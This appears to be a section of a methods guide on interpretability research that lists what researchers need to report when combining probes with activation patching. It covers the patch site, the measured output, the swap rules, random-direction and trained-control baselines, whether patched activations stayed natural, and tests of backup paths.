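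### What to report

Other researchers can check a claim that combines a probe and a patch only if they know the following:

- The site, including the layer, the token and any subspace, and whether the probe and the patch used the same one. If the researchers searched many sites, they should say how many and test the chosen one on new data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) makes the same demand for experiments that remove attention heads.
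- The output measured. Accuracy that is already at its lowest can't fall any further, so a score that still has room to move is safer. In one of Asiaee's experiments, the same kind of swap gave a fidelity of 0.674 when judged by the top answer and 0.578 when judged by the probabilities.
- The prompt set and the rule for choosing swaps, including the share made between groups. Asiaee compared a digit-recognising network with a compressed version of it. The two agreed 98.4% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.
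- A baseline of random directions, with changes of the same size. If the researchers trained the direction, they also need a control with the same training. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains its controls on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped. A randomly initialised network is another useful control, since Sutter and colleagues reached high scores on such networks with flexible maps.
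- Whether the patched activations stayed natural. The researchers should say whether they replaced the whole activation or only part of it, and whether later neurons stayed within the ranges they have in ordinary runs.
- Whether they tested backup paths when a patch had no effect, with the results both before and after holding those paths fixed.
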